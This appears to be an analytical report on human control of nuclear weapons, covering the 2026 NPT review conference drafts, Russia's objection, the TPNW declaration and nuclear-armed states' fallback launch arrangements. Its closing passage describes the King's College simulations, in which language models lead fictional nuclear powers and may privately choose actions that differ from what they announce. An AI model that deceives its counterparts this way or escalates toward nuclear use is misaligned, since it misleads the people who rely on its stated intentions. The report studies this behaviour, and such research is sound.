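Mexico's resolution left follow-up to existing bodies, including meetings of treaty members, and two such meetings took up human control the next year. The NPT's review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president included a call for human control in the first three drafts of the final document but left it out of the last two. In December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed on a similar call at a meeting that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

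### Five drafts

The NPT has 191 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, and its review conferences adopt a final document only by consensus. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations, presided over the 2026 conference. He circulated his first draft on 6 May to leave more time for negotiation, and revised it four times. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, considered it highly unusual to circulate a draft so early.

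| Version | Date | On human control | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 May | "human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Emerging technologies, without naming AI |
| First revision | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Second revision | 17 May | As on 13 May, with "full and effective" in place of "effective" | Risks, including those of AI, and potential benefits |
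| Third revision | 21 May | Nothing | Discussions on "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Final text | 22 May | Nothing | As on 21 May |

The wording of the first two versions comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned comparison on the website of the chatbot Claude, labelled as unverified. The wording of the second revision comes from a sequel with the same title. Both sources need some caution, but they match the phrases that the Arms Control Association, the UN press service and Elbahtimy quote from the drafts.

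In the first draft, Viet proposed that the conference call for human control over the weapons themselves. Read broadly, that could cover everything from storage to launch, although the sentence did not mention the information that reaches a leader. He also proposed "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all the treaty's members. The draft included measures against interference with command networks and against the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, which can lead a state to mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones.

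Many delegations backed the sentence on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and several thought the draft paid too little attention to AI in nuclear command. Viet revised the draft a week later to accommodate both groups, but he replaced "nuclear weapons" with "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" instead of covering both the weapons and the decisions. This narrowed the sentence that some delegations had wanted to make firmer.

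The new sentence combined two earlier promises. Britain, France and the United States used the phrase "control and involvement" in 2022, and the focus on the decision resembles what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Viet left out the most demanding part of the 2022 clause, which covers the actions that inform and execute a decision. He also proposed that the conference welcome nuclear-weapon states' earlier statements on the subject. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the new reference to AI resulted from pressure by several states.

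In the second revision, Viet removed the two named dangers and added the aim of maximizing the benefits of new technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. Britain, France and the United States had complained the previous October that Mexico's resolution included too little about benefits. By 17 May, apart from the discussions with other members, the paragraph contained few requests that went beyond what the five had already said separately.

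Four days later the sentence was gone, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found only a mention of emerging technologies in a list of possible topics for talks on reducing risk. The final text, which Viet issued around midnight as the last day began, did not restore the sentence.

### Russia's objection

*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the wording. Mexico and South Korea are on opposite sides of the main dispute over disarmament, so the wording had support from both. Cambodia's delegation argued that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

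Russia called the reference unnecessary, and Viet dropped it. According to a commentary on InDepthNews, Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in the earlier drafts. Neither account gives the full Russian statement, so Russia's reasons have to be inferred from what it has said elsewhere.

One possible reason is that the Russian government believes it already keeps humans in control, and so may see no need for a conference to ask for it. In its national report for the conference, it wrote that it ensures "on an ongoing basis" that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association, which used a machine translation. This includes "strict oversight" by the country's highest military and political leaders.

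The report's wording covers more than the decision to launch, but it does not specify which steps people must carry out. The promise of oversight by the top leadership also fits badly with Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after those leaders had been killed. If Russia still operates it, officers in a bunker might exercise judgement, but their superiors would be dead or unreachable. The translation is too rough to support finer distinctions.

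Russia had set out its view of military AI more fully in comments to the United Nations in December 2024. It described human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint and held that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It wanted to keep several undefined terms out of international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement", and technical standards such as traceability and explainability. Viet's sentence contained none of these terms.

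The rest of the paragraph may have bothered Moscow more than the sentence did. It invited all 191 parties to discuss human control and agree on measures, whereas Russia had argued at the General Assembly that AI in nuclear command should be discussed mainly among the nuclear-armed states. That would explain why Russia made the promise in its own report but opposed it in a common text. Still, Viet might have met this objection by cutting the invitation and keeping the sentence, and there is no public sign that Russia proposed this.

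### Britain, France, the United States and China

The other four nuclear-weapon states had endorsed human control before the conference, and the American and French national reports had just reaffirmed it. The Arms Control Association's reports from New York and the UN's summary of the closing session record none of the four defending the paragraph against Russia or joining its objection. Some of the bargaining took place in private, so one of them may have spoken up then.

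The five nuclear-weapon states showed their priorities in the open sessions. On 15 May the French delegate refused to accept any reference to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or to the humanitarian and environmental consequences of those weapons. The Americans opposed the passages on the nuclear test ban treaty, and wanted better ways to detect very small tests instead of a call to bring the treaty into force. China objected to a passage on bringing more states into arms control, which resembled an American proposal for talks among the five states. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, the day after Viet first named AI in the paragraph. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed denuclearization, but he did not claim any commitments.

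On 21 May, the day the sentence disappeared, Britain, France and the United States issued a joint statement. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), it urged the five to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures", and supported better monitoring of nuclear tests. This summary of the statement does not mention human control, which the same three governments had proposed in 2022 as a way to reduce risk.

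On the last day, the American delegate told the conference that the United States had been "prepared to join" the final text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That text did not contain the promise his government had repeated that month. China's delegate regretted the lack of consensus, and Britain's used his closing remarks to criticize Iran. Most likely all four governments could have accepted the sentence, but none thought it worth a quarrel with Moscow.

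A determined majority could sometimes keep wording that a nuclear-weapon state disliked. The United States tried to remove the language supporting the test ban treaty, and Flatoff and Kimball credit the treaty's many supporters with keeping it in. Precedent helped those supporters, because earlier review conferences had endorsed the test ban, while none had ever adopted a sentence on human control. It also helped that 178 countries had ratified the treaty and that China and Russia were not trying to remove the language.

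### A bargaining chip, or a shorter text

Sethi and Samudra conclude from the deletion that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations". They note that Mexico's resolution had called for human control only months before and that these states would not accept even a softer version.

Proponents of the bargaining-chip theory offer only timing as evidence, and they name a single objector. The theory fits Britain, France and the United States poorly, because they had already made the promise publicly without asking for anything in return, which made it hard to trade later. China had also endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in Lima. The five had no active talks on putting the principle into practice, so there was no negotiation in which to use the promise as a bargaining chip.

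The theory fits Russia somewhat better. Russia had never joined another nuclear-armed state in a statement on human control, so its agreement might still have been worth something to the United States. Reports in November that Russia, China and the United States were discussing such a statement are consistent with this. But the Shenzhen declaration contained no sentence on human control, and nobody has reported what Russia might have wanted in exchange.

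A simpler explanation is that Viet shortened and softened much of the draft between the second and third revisions. He cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 paragraphs to seven. Removing a call on Russia and the United States to keep to the limits of New START suited Washington, and removing a passage expressing grave concern about Ukraine's nuclear facilities suited Moscow. He also weakened the whole passage on reducing risk. The second revision had called on the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures such as the lowest feasible alert levels and data exchanges, but in the third he asked them only to "explore voluntary measures".

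Viet was evidently cutting whatever might prevent consensus, and Russia had shown four years earlier that it would block a document alone. On the last night he dropped two more paragraphs, on North Korea's nuclear programme and the safety of a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, apparently because Russia objected. He could easily give up a sentence that Russia opposed and nobody treated as essential.

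The supporters also had bigger worries. In its closing statement, Mexico attacked another change, which replaced a reference to the humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons with one to the consequences of "nuclear war". It called this an attempt to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". South Korea's delegate regretted that the text no longer contained even a simple message to North Korea. Neither government seems to have publicly made human control a condition of its support.

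Flatoff and Kimball describe the five as working together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number of their weapons and the role of those weapons in their policies. A commitment to human control would not require either reduction. It may have suffered from the same general preference for a vague text, but there is no direct evidence that the five coordinated against it.

### Why the conference failed

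The sentence had been removed before the conference broke down and played no part in the breakdown. On the last day, delegates disagreed over paragraph 15, the only one Viet had left in brackets as unresolved. It ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball. Iran rejected that language and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage about attacks on its nuclear facilities, which Israel and the United States had bombed in 2025 and 2026.

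Viet announced that there was no consensus and withdrew the text rather than put it to the conference and force one side to block it in public. He later explained that he wanted to remain neutral. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, believes that other disagreements might also have prevented agreement on the text, and that by then many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

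If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would probably have adopted a final document without the sentence that supporters of human control wanted. In one respect, the failure to agree avoided a setback for them, because Russia could have cited that document as proof that the treaty's members had considered the idea and left it out.

The failure did cost them a chance to question the nuclear-weapon states. In the third revision, Viet had proposed that every review conference hold a session on each of the five countries' national reports, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions from other members in advance. A delegation could have asked Russia what "decisive role" means, or the United States which actions a person must take "in all cases". The final version weakened the plan by limiting it to the next review cycle and moving the discussion to a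 "private plenary", which Elbahtimy took to mean a meeting without outside organizations. On the last day the United States, with Japan's support, tried to save the provisions on the review process as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed taking one part out of the package, and the proposal failed.

### The Prohibition Treaty's parties

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, held its first review conference at the United Nations from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty has 75 parties. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it attended, along with 46 observers, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presided. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

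In their declaration, the parties warned that nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if governments built AI and other new technologies into early-warning, command and communication systems. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Associated Press quotes the warning but paraphrases the request, so it is unclear whether the parties asked for control over the systems, the weapons or the decision to use them.

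The request goes further than the other texts because it explicitly mentions early warning, the stage at which Petrov judged the 1983 alarm to be false. Even the 2022 clause covers early warning only implicitly, through the word "informing". The request also went to all nine nuclear-armed states, whereas the NPT drafts dealt with the statements of the five that the treaty recognises.

In 2023 many governments had resisted an American text on human control because they feared it would legitimize nuclear weapons. Now the states most committed to abolishing the weapons were asking their owners to keep them under human control. The declaration containing this request also calls an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military and security doctrines "imperative", which made it hard to read the request as acceptance of the weapons. Some of these states, including Mexico and Austria,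 had already sponsored resolution 80/23, so the change had begun before December.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the absent governments. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Both governments had domestic reasons to act, and a campaigner has an interest in claiming the credit. The parties also had a UN-managed programme that matches communities harmed by testing with offers of help, although they postponed a trust fund. They had nothing comparable to offer on human control of nuclear launches, and none of Parke's examples showed movement on it.

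### Agreement with and without the nuclear states

At the NPT conference, the supporters of human control had to persuade governments that could veto the text. Viet narrowed the sentence to what the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted and added praise for their statements, but a single objection still removed it. The consensus rule also let the other four stay silent without consequence. Britain and France had to vote on Mexico's resolution at the General Assembly and explain their votes, whereas at the NPT conference in May they could leave the objection to Russia.

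Agreement there on a sentence about human control would have been valuable because it would have been the first on the subject that all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted together. Governments still cite the final documents of 2000 and 2010 when they argue about disarmament, but those documents also show the limits of such agreements. In 2026 the nuclear-weapon states would not plainly reaffirm their 2000 undertaking to eliminate their arsenals, and the draft included it only as a recalled commitment, with a qualification.

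No government at the December conference had a nuclear command system to defend, so the parties could write a request that covered early warning and all nine nuclear-armed states. No government that received the request had to answer it. The declaration also did little to show wider support, since 118 countries had voted for Mexico's resolution a year earlier and only 75 belong to the treaty. It did keep the request in circulation after the NPT conference had failed to agree on one.

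Even a complete success at the NPT conference in May would have involved only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because the other four did not take part as members. The NPT's members will next meet in Vienna in 2028 to prepare for the 2031 review conference in New York.

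## How the smaller nuclear-armed states command their weapons, and what they have promised

All six smaller nuclear states have reason to fear a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the few people who can order a launch before they give the order. A government can prepare for one by authorizing other people in advance to launch, by leaving them written orders, or by building a machine that retaliates on its own. Most of the six have published only part of their arrangements.

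| State | Who can order a launch | If that person is dead or cut off | Statements on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | Deputies named in a crisis; letters aboard submarines | Own promise and joint clause, 2022; Seoul text, 2024 |
| France | President | Constitutional succession; wartime plans secret | Joint clause, 2022; Seoul text, 2024 |
| India | Political council under the prime minister | Alternate chains of command, details secret | Statements at the UN, 2025 and 2026, and in Geneva, 2026 |
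| Pakistan | National Command Authority | Unpublished | Seoul text, 2024; UN submission |
| Israel | Presumably the prime minister | Unpublished | None known |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | "Automatic" strike; delegation to a nuclear command | None known |

### Britain's letters of last resort

The fullest public account of the British system is *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), which draws only on information that was already public. Its author, John Gower, is a retired rear admiral who worked on nuclear command at the defence ministry until 2014. According to Gower, only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies to decide if the prime minister dies. A few ministers and officials advise. The armed forces advise on whether an option is feasible but have no formal say in whether to launch. Gower considers this a significant difference from every other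 nuclear-weapon state.

The prime minister would send the order from one of several secure sites in and around London, the main one deep beneath the defence ministry. Two authenticated operators handle the message at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it.

A large enough attack could destroy the prime minister, the deputies and the means of sending an order. After a Cabinet Office briefing, each new prime minister therefore writes to the captains of the four missile submarines, telling them what to do if that happens. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters contain. Forces News says they are identical and handwritten, and locked in a safe inside another safe. It says the possible instructions are thought to be to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the captain's own judgement, or to place the submarine under American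 or Australian command if possible.

The government kept the arrangement secret until 2008, when it disclosed it for a BBC radio programme. In 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer and had new letters to write, the defence ministry said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it held no information on the options, according to Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*. This is less surprising given Gower's account that the Cabinet Office gives the briefing.

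A captain who suspects that Britain has been destroyed must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. The submarine has no electronic locks that need a code from shore, and Gower infers that it sails with everything required for a launch. Preventing a mistaken last-resort launch therefore depends on the checks and the people who carry them out.

The letters are compatible with the 2022 clause on human control and involvement because people make the decision and carry it out. A prime minister decides, perhaps years earlier and with no knowledge of the war in question, and officers establish that the conditions are met and launch. If Britain ever let software conclude from radio silence that the country had been destroyed, it would be automating a step that surely counts as "informing" the decision under the clause.

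Two of the reported options fit Britain's promises less well, though neither involves a machine. A captain told to use his own judgement would make the decision himself, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise of "human political control" at all times. Placing the submarine under a foreign navy would stretch the phrase "sovereign decisions". Britain has a precedent for leaving the choice to an officer. Before submarines took over the nuclear role in the late 1960s, the head of the Royal Air Force's bomber force could release the weapons as a last resort.

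### France's president and the question of succession

France's strategic review of July 2025 makes the use of nuclear weapons the "sole responsibility" of the president and links this authority to the president's direct election. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reproduces the text. The president alone also judges which interests are vital enough to defend with nuclear weapons, and successive presidents have deliberately kept those interests vague. President Macron has offered to discuss with European partners how French nuclear weapons contribute to their security, but France will not share the decision to use them.

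The doctrine also allows France one "nuclear warning", a strike it would not repeat, to convince an aggressor that the nature of the conflict has changed. The president would have to judge what the aggressor intended and how it would react, so a pre-set or automatic response would suit this part of the doctrine badly.

France's public rules on succession are in its constitution and were not written for nuclear war. If the presidency falls vacant, or the Constitutional Council finds that the president cannot serve, the president of the Senate takes over temporarily, or the government does if the Senate president cannot serve either. These rules work for a death in office or a serious illness, but after a strike on Paris the Council might be unable to meet and the Senate president might also be dead. France presumably has faster arrangements, but it has published nothing like the British account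 of the letters of last resort.

France is more open about preventing a launch the president has not ordered. Its Defence Code separates the chain responsible for the security of the weapons from the chain that would carry out an order, and the government reports to parliament on the system, according to Berghofer. A special gendarmerie unit helps guard the weapons. None of this shows who could give an order if the president could not.

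The Arms Control Association lists no French promise on human control apart from the joint clause and later texts that repeat or cite it. A secret French line of succession would be consistent with the clause, as Britain's letters are, as long as it ended with a person.

### India and Pakistan

In January 2003 the Indian government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A second council, under the national security adviser, provides advice and carries out the Political Council's orders. The government also said that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but did not say who belonged to them.

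Those chains matter a great deal to India because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If it keeps that promise, any Indian launch would follow a nuclear attack that might have killed some of its leaders. A government that intends to launch only after an attack also does not have to act on a satellite alarm within minutes.

In 2025 India told the General Assembly's First Committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", according to the Arms Control Association. That October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the First Committee that India supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raised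 "real questions", according to News India Times.

Misri's sentence goes further than Tewari's, which stated a principle for all countries and covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Misri's phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising the alert level or moving missiles out of storage, and "will remain" is a promise about India's own conduct. The two men may not have intended any difference, since diplomats often rephrase a settled position. Neither sentence covers the information behind a decision, so India's political council could honour both while relying entirely on software for its account of what had happened. India has argued that AI could improve nuclear command, which gives it a reason not to rule out AI at that stage.

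Tewari offered to turn India's policy of no first use into a multilateral legal arrangement, but there is no report of a similar offer on human control. He also recalled the resolution on reducing nuclear danger that India has brought to the Assembly since 1998. It calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. If the nuclear powers did so, their leaders would have more time to question a warning. None of the statements on human control would give them that time.

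Pakistan's National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, writes in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the country has a weak early-warning system. Pakistan has not published a line of succession or a plan for the loss of the authority's members.

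The gap matters more because of Pakistan's short-range missiles, which it built to stop an invasion by India's larger conventional forces. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Foreign analysts have long asked whether officers near the front would need advance authority to fire these missiles before Indian troops overran their positions. Pakistani officials have maintained that control remains centralised.

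Pakistan responded to resolution 79/239 with a submission to the United Nations on military AI. It noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The word "meaningful" suggests that it might not be enough for a leader merely to approve a computer's recommendation.

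In the submission, however, Pakistan recommends the commitment to others and does not say it has made the commitment itself. The term "nuclear-weapon states", read strictly, also excludes Pakistan. Its endorsement of the Seoul text comes closer to a commitment and covers more than the launch decision itself. India has not endorsed that text. The Arms Control Association lists no joint statement by India and Pakistan, although a false alarm in either country would endanger the other first.

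### Israel

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no official account of who could order their use. Outsiders generally assume that the prime minister would decide, perhaps together with the defence minister. Many analysts believe that Israeli submarines can carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and the submarines might survive an attack that destroyed the government. Nobody outside the country knows what orders their captains would have in that case, or whether they carry an equivalent of Britain's letters of last resort.

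The Arms Control Association's list of promises has no entry for Israel. Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons largely explains this, since a government can hardly promise to keep people in charge of weapons it does not admit to having. But Israel could vote on a general text without admitting anything, and it voted against resolution 80/23 rather than abstaining as India and Pakistan did.

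Israel gave no public reason for its vote on the nuclear command resolution. On the same day it voted against the broader resolution on military AI, which made no demands about nuclear command, so it may have objected to the United Nations taking up military AI at all. The nuclear command vote is therefore poor evidence that Israel wants to automate anything in its nuclear forces.

### What "automatic" means in North Korea

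North Korea has published more than India, Pakistan or Israel about what it would do if its nuclear command came under attack. On 8 September 2022 its parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un, as president of the State Affairs Commission, "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces. A command organization whose members he appoints helps him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. If a hostile attack puts the command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* describes this provision as new.

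The condition is loose because a command system can be in danger before anyone has damaged it, and the passages that foreign analysts quote do not specify who would judge whether it is. *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) reports that the provision responds to South Korean plans to strike North Korea's missiles and possibly its leaders, and that Kim named those plans in his speech on the law.

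Lee takes "automatic" in North Korea's law to mean launch by a machine, and expects something like the Soviet Perimeter system. He thinks reading the law as delegating authority to other people goes too far. He adds that much depends on North Korea's technology and that such a system is probably a long-term aim. Even Perimeter, however, reportedly still needed officers in a bunker to fire its command rockets.

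Other analysts think the law describes orders to people. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares several ways Kim could make retaliation possible without him. He could name a line of successors, leave military officers some discretion in carrying out an order he had already given, or grant them conditional authority to launch if they lost contact with him. The paper argues that the law comes closest to a simpler arrangement, in which Kim prepares or records an order that commanders receive when he fears an attack might remove him. Surviving leaders would not review the plan. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Smith that a technical "dead hand" seemed unlikely for now. He expected organizational steps, such as a senior party official releasing the weapons by confirming Kim's death.

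Kim Jong Un has a motive to have a machine, rather than a successor, order nuclear retaliation if he is killed. He replaces his senior commanders unusually often, which suggests that he does not trust them much, and a successor might hold back in order to survive. A machine would also make the threat of retaliation more believable to South Korea and the United States.

Such a machine would be hard to build, though. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so its attack on Kim would be conventional, and a North Korean machine would have to distinguish the destruction of his headquarters from an accident, a power failure or a limited raid. A mistake would start a nuclear war and probably end Kim's rule. The role that the law gives to the command organization also suggests that people, not a machine, would launch the strike,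 and on balance that reading is more likely.

Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution, adopted in March 2026, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the nuclear command organization, in the translation given by the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). South Korea's government released the text in May. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea put it online in November, confirming earlier reports of those powers. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) also counts Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces among the main changes.

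Some news coverage confused North Korea's constitution with its 2022 law. The headline of Bulin's report, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, places the automatic strike in the constitution, but the article attributes it to the 2022 law. Article 89 of the constitution, as translated, contains no automatic mechanism. It permits Kim to hand authority to a group of people, which would be unnecessary if a machine would act without them. The 2022 law is still relevant, and North Korea could combine delegation with a pre-set plan.

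Analysts disagree on how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War reads it as North Korea's first mention of delegation and connects it to the wider dispersal of the country's missiles, whose crews might lose contact with Pyongyang in a war. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the article merely publicizes existing plans. Bulin, relaying a South Korean newspaper, suggests that the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January and the Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February prompted the change. Those events could explain why Kim wanted the arrangement in the constitution even if it was years old.

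North Korea has made no known promise of human control, and it voted against resolution 80/23. At a party congress in early 2026 Kim called for developing AI for national defence, but there is no public evidence that he meant nuclear command.

### People with orders, and machines without people

A British captain with a letter, an Indian official in an alternate chain of command and a North Korean officer with Kim's plan would all be acting on decisions or authority from someone who might be dead. Because each is still a person who could refuse, these arrangements satisfy the joint clause of 2022, the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, the Indian and Pakistani statements, and resolution 80/23. Only Britain's wording, "human political control", fits awkwardly, and only if a letter leaves the choice to the captain.

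A machine that detected the loss of the leadership and fired the missiles by itself would break the 2022 clause, because no human would be involved in carrying out the decision, and it would also violate the resolution. A government bound only by a sentence like India's might argue that a human had taken the decision by approving the plan. That argument is weak because the machine would still determine whether the time to launch had come, which the dead leader could not have decided in advance.

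In practice, a launch carried out by officers can differ little from an automatic one. If 38 North's reading of the 2022 law is right, North Korean officers would transmit a prepared order to hit prepared targets, with little information about the attack and no invitation to reconsider. But an officer who doubted that Kim was dead might hesitate, which an automatic system could not do.

Britain, France, India and Pakistan can keep every fallback they are known to have, because their statements rule out only a machine that launches unaided, which none of them is known to want. Israel and North Korea have promised nothing of the kind and remain free to build such a machine. Of the six, only North Korea has written "automatic" retaliation into law, so a common rule would be most likely to constrain Kim, if he accepted it and does intend to use a machine. If the law instead refers to standing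 orders to officers, he could make the same promise as the first four states without changing the law.

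## What the promises cover, and whether anyone can check them

Four texts on human control of nuclear weapons have the support of more than one government. They differ in which stages of a launch they cover, who accepted them, and what governments are supposed to do next.

| Text | Stages covered | Accepted by | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | Every "critical" action that informs or executes the decision | Britain, France, United States | None on human control |
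| Lima statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China, United States | None |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Same as the working paper | 61 states, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States | Ideas for governing military AI in general; no reporting on the nuclear clause |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Published doctrine, voluntary reports, common understandings, an agenda item in 2026 |

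China has accepted only the narrowest of the four texts. Only the resolution calls for follow-up on nuclear command in particular, and the governments with something to report declined to support it. None of the four is legally binding, so "forbids" here means only that a government doing the thing would contradict the text.

### Three hard examples

| Example | Working paper and Seoul Blueprint | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 |
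|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks strike options for a leader with six minutes | Permitted if an officer reviews the list | Permitted | Permitted under supervision |
| People accept every alert from an AI warning system | Permitted on paper, arguably a breach | Not covered | Permitted under supervision |
| Missiles launch automatically unless a person cancels | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if the system uses AI |

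In the first example, a program scores the prepared strike plans during an attack and puts one at the top of the list. The Lima statement permits this because the president still chooses. The working paper's clause would require a person to control the ranking and take part in it, since ranking the plans is part of informing the decision and it would be hard to argue that this step isn't critical. The officer who briefs the president could meet that condition by looking over the list first. But Blair estimates that the briefing might last only half a minute, which leaves no time to redo the ranking. The clause would rule out only a list that went straight from the program to the president. Under resolution 80/23, an officer who could switch the program off would arguably be enough.

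None of the texts distinguishes between ranking options during a crisis and ranking them months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats AI target selection before a conflict as less risky than AI advice during a crisis. Planners have time to check the results before a conflict, but in a crisis there is little time and no known right answer to compare the advice with. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, would keep AI out of target selection both in war plans and during a war. His rule is simpler, but it would also stop planners from using AI to find options that would kill fewer civilians.

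In the second example, an AI monitors the satellite and radar data, and an officer who has never rejected an alert confirms each one before it goes to the president. The Lima statement does not cover this stage, but the working paper's clause does, and under it the officer is involved and formally in control. Because the clause requires both control and involvement, the better reading is probably that a person who never refuses may not be in control. But the officer's record alone could not prove a breach, because there may have been no false alerts to reject. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about "distortions in decision-making environments", but ordinary supervision would still satisfy its demand for "oversight".

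In the third example, a system detects nuclear explosions, starts a countdown and fires unless an officer cancels. A government might want such a system to make its threat of retaliation more believable, and researchers have tested this effect in survey experiments. The working paper's clause forbids the system on any natural reading, because a launch is critical to executing the decision and a person who only watches takes no part in the launch.

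The Lima statement is less clear, because a government could describe the power to cancel a launch as control over the decision. China's state news agency made this harder to argue by reporting that the two presidents wanted human control "instead of AI". Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to declare that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The countdown does this, but the passage applies only to systems that contain AI. A launcher built from 1980s electronics, with a cancel button, would probably satisfy the resolution, because it would have to meet only the general demand for control and oversight.

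### Deference to the computer

The first two examples depend on a person who could say no, but research on automation bias suggests that people often don't. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse, missing problems it had not flagged and following its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

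Something similar happened in combat in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

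Nuclear warning officers have better reason to be sceptical, since every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was new. But a more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms, and officers who rarely saw one might lose the habit of checking. Their superiors could test this by putting false alerts into exercises and counting how many the officers rejected, much as airport authorities add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. They would have to keep the exercises separate from the working system to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979.

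Leaders can also defer to software before it has recommended anything. Kimball quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that using AI to combine data from many sources "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders see. A president who receives one clear picture of a battle may not realize that the underlying reports disagreed.

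### The King's College simulations

Deference would matter less if the software gave cautious advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) behaved as leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers. Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

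On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then announced its intended action and privately chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without a numerical order. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side was told it was an accident.

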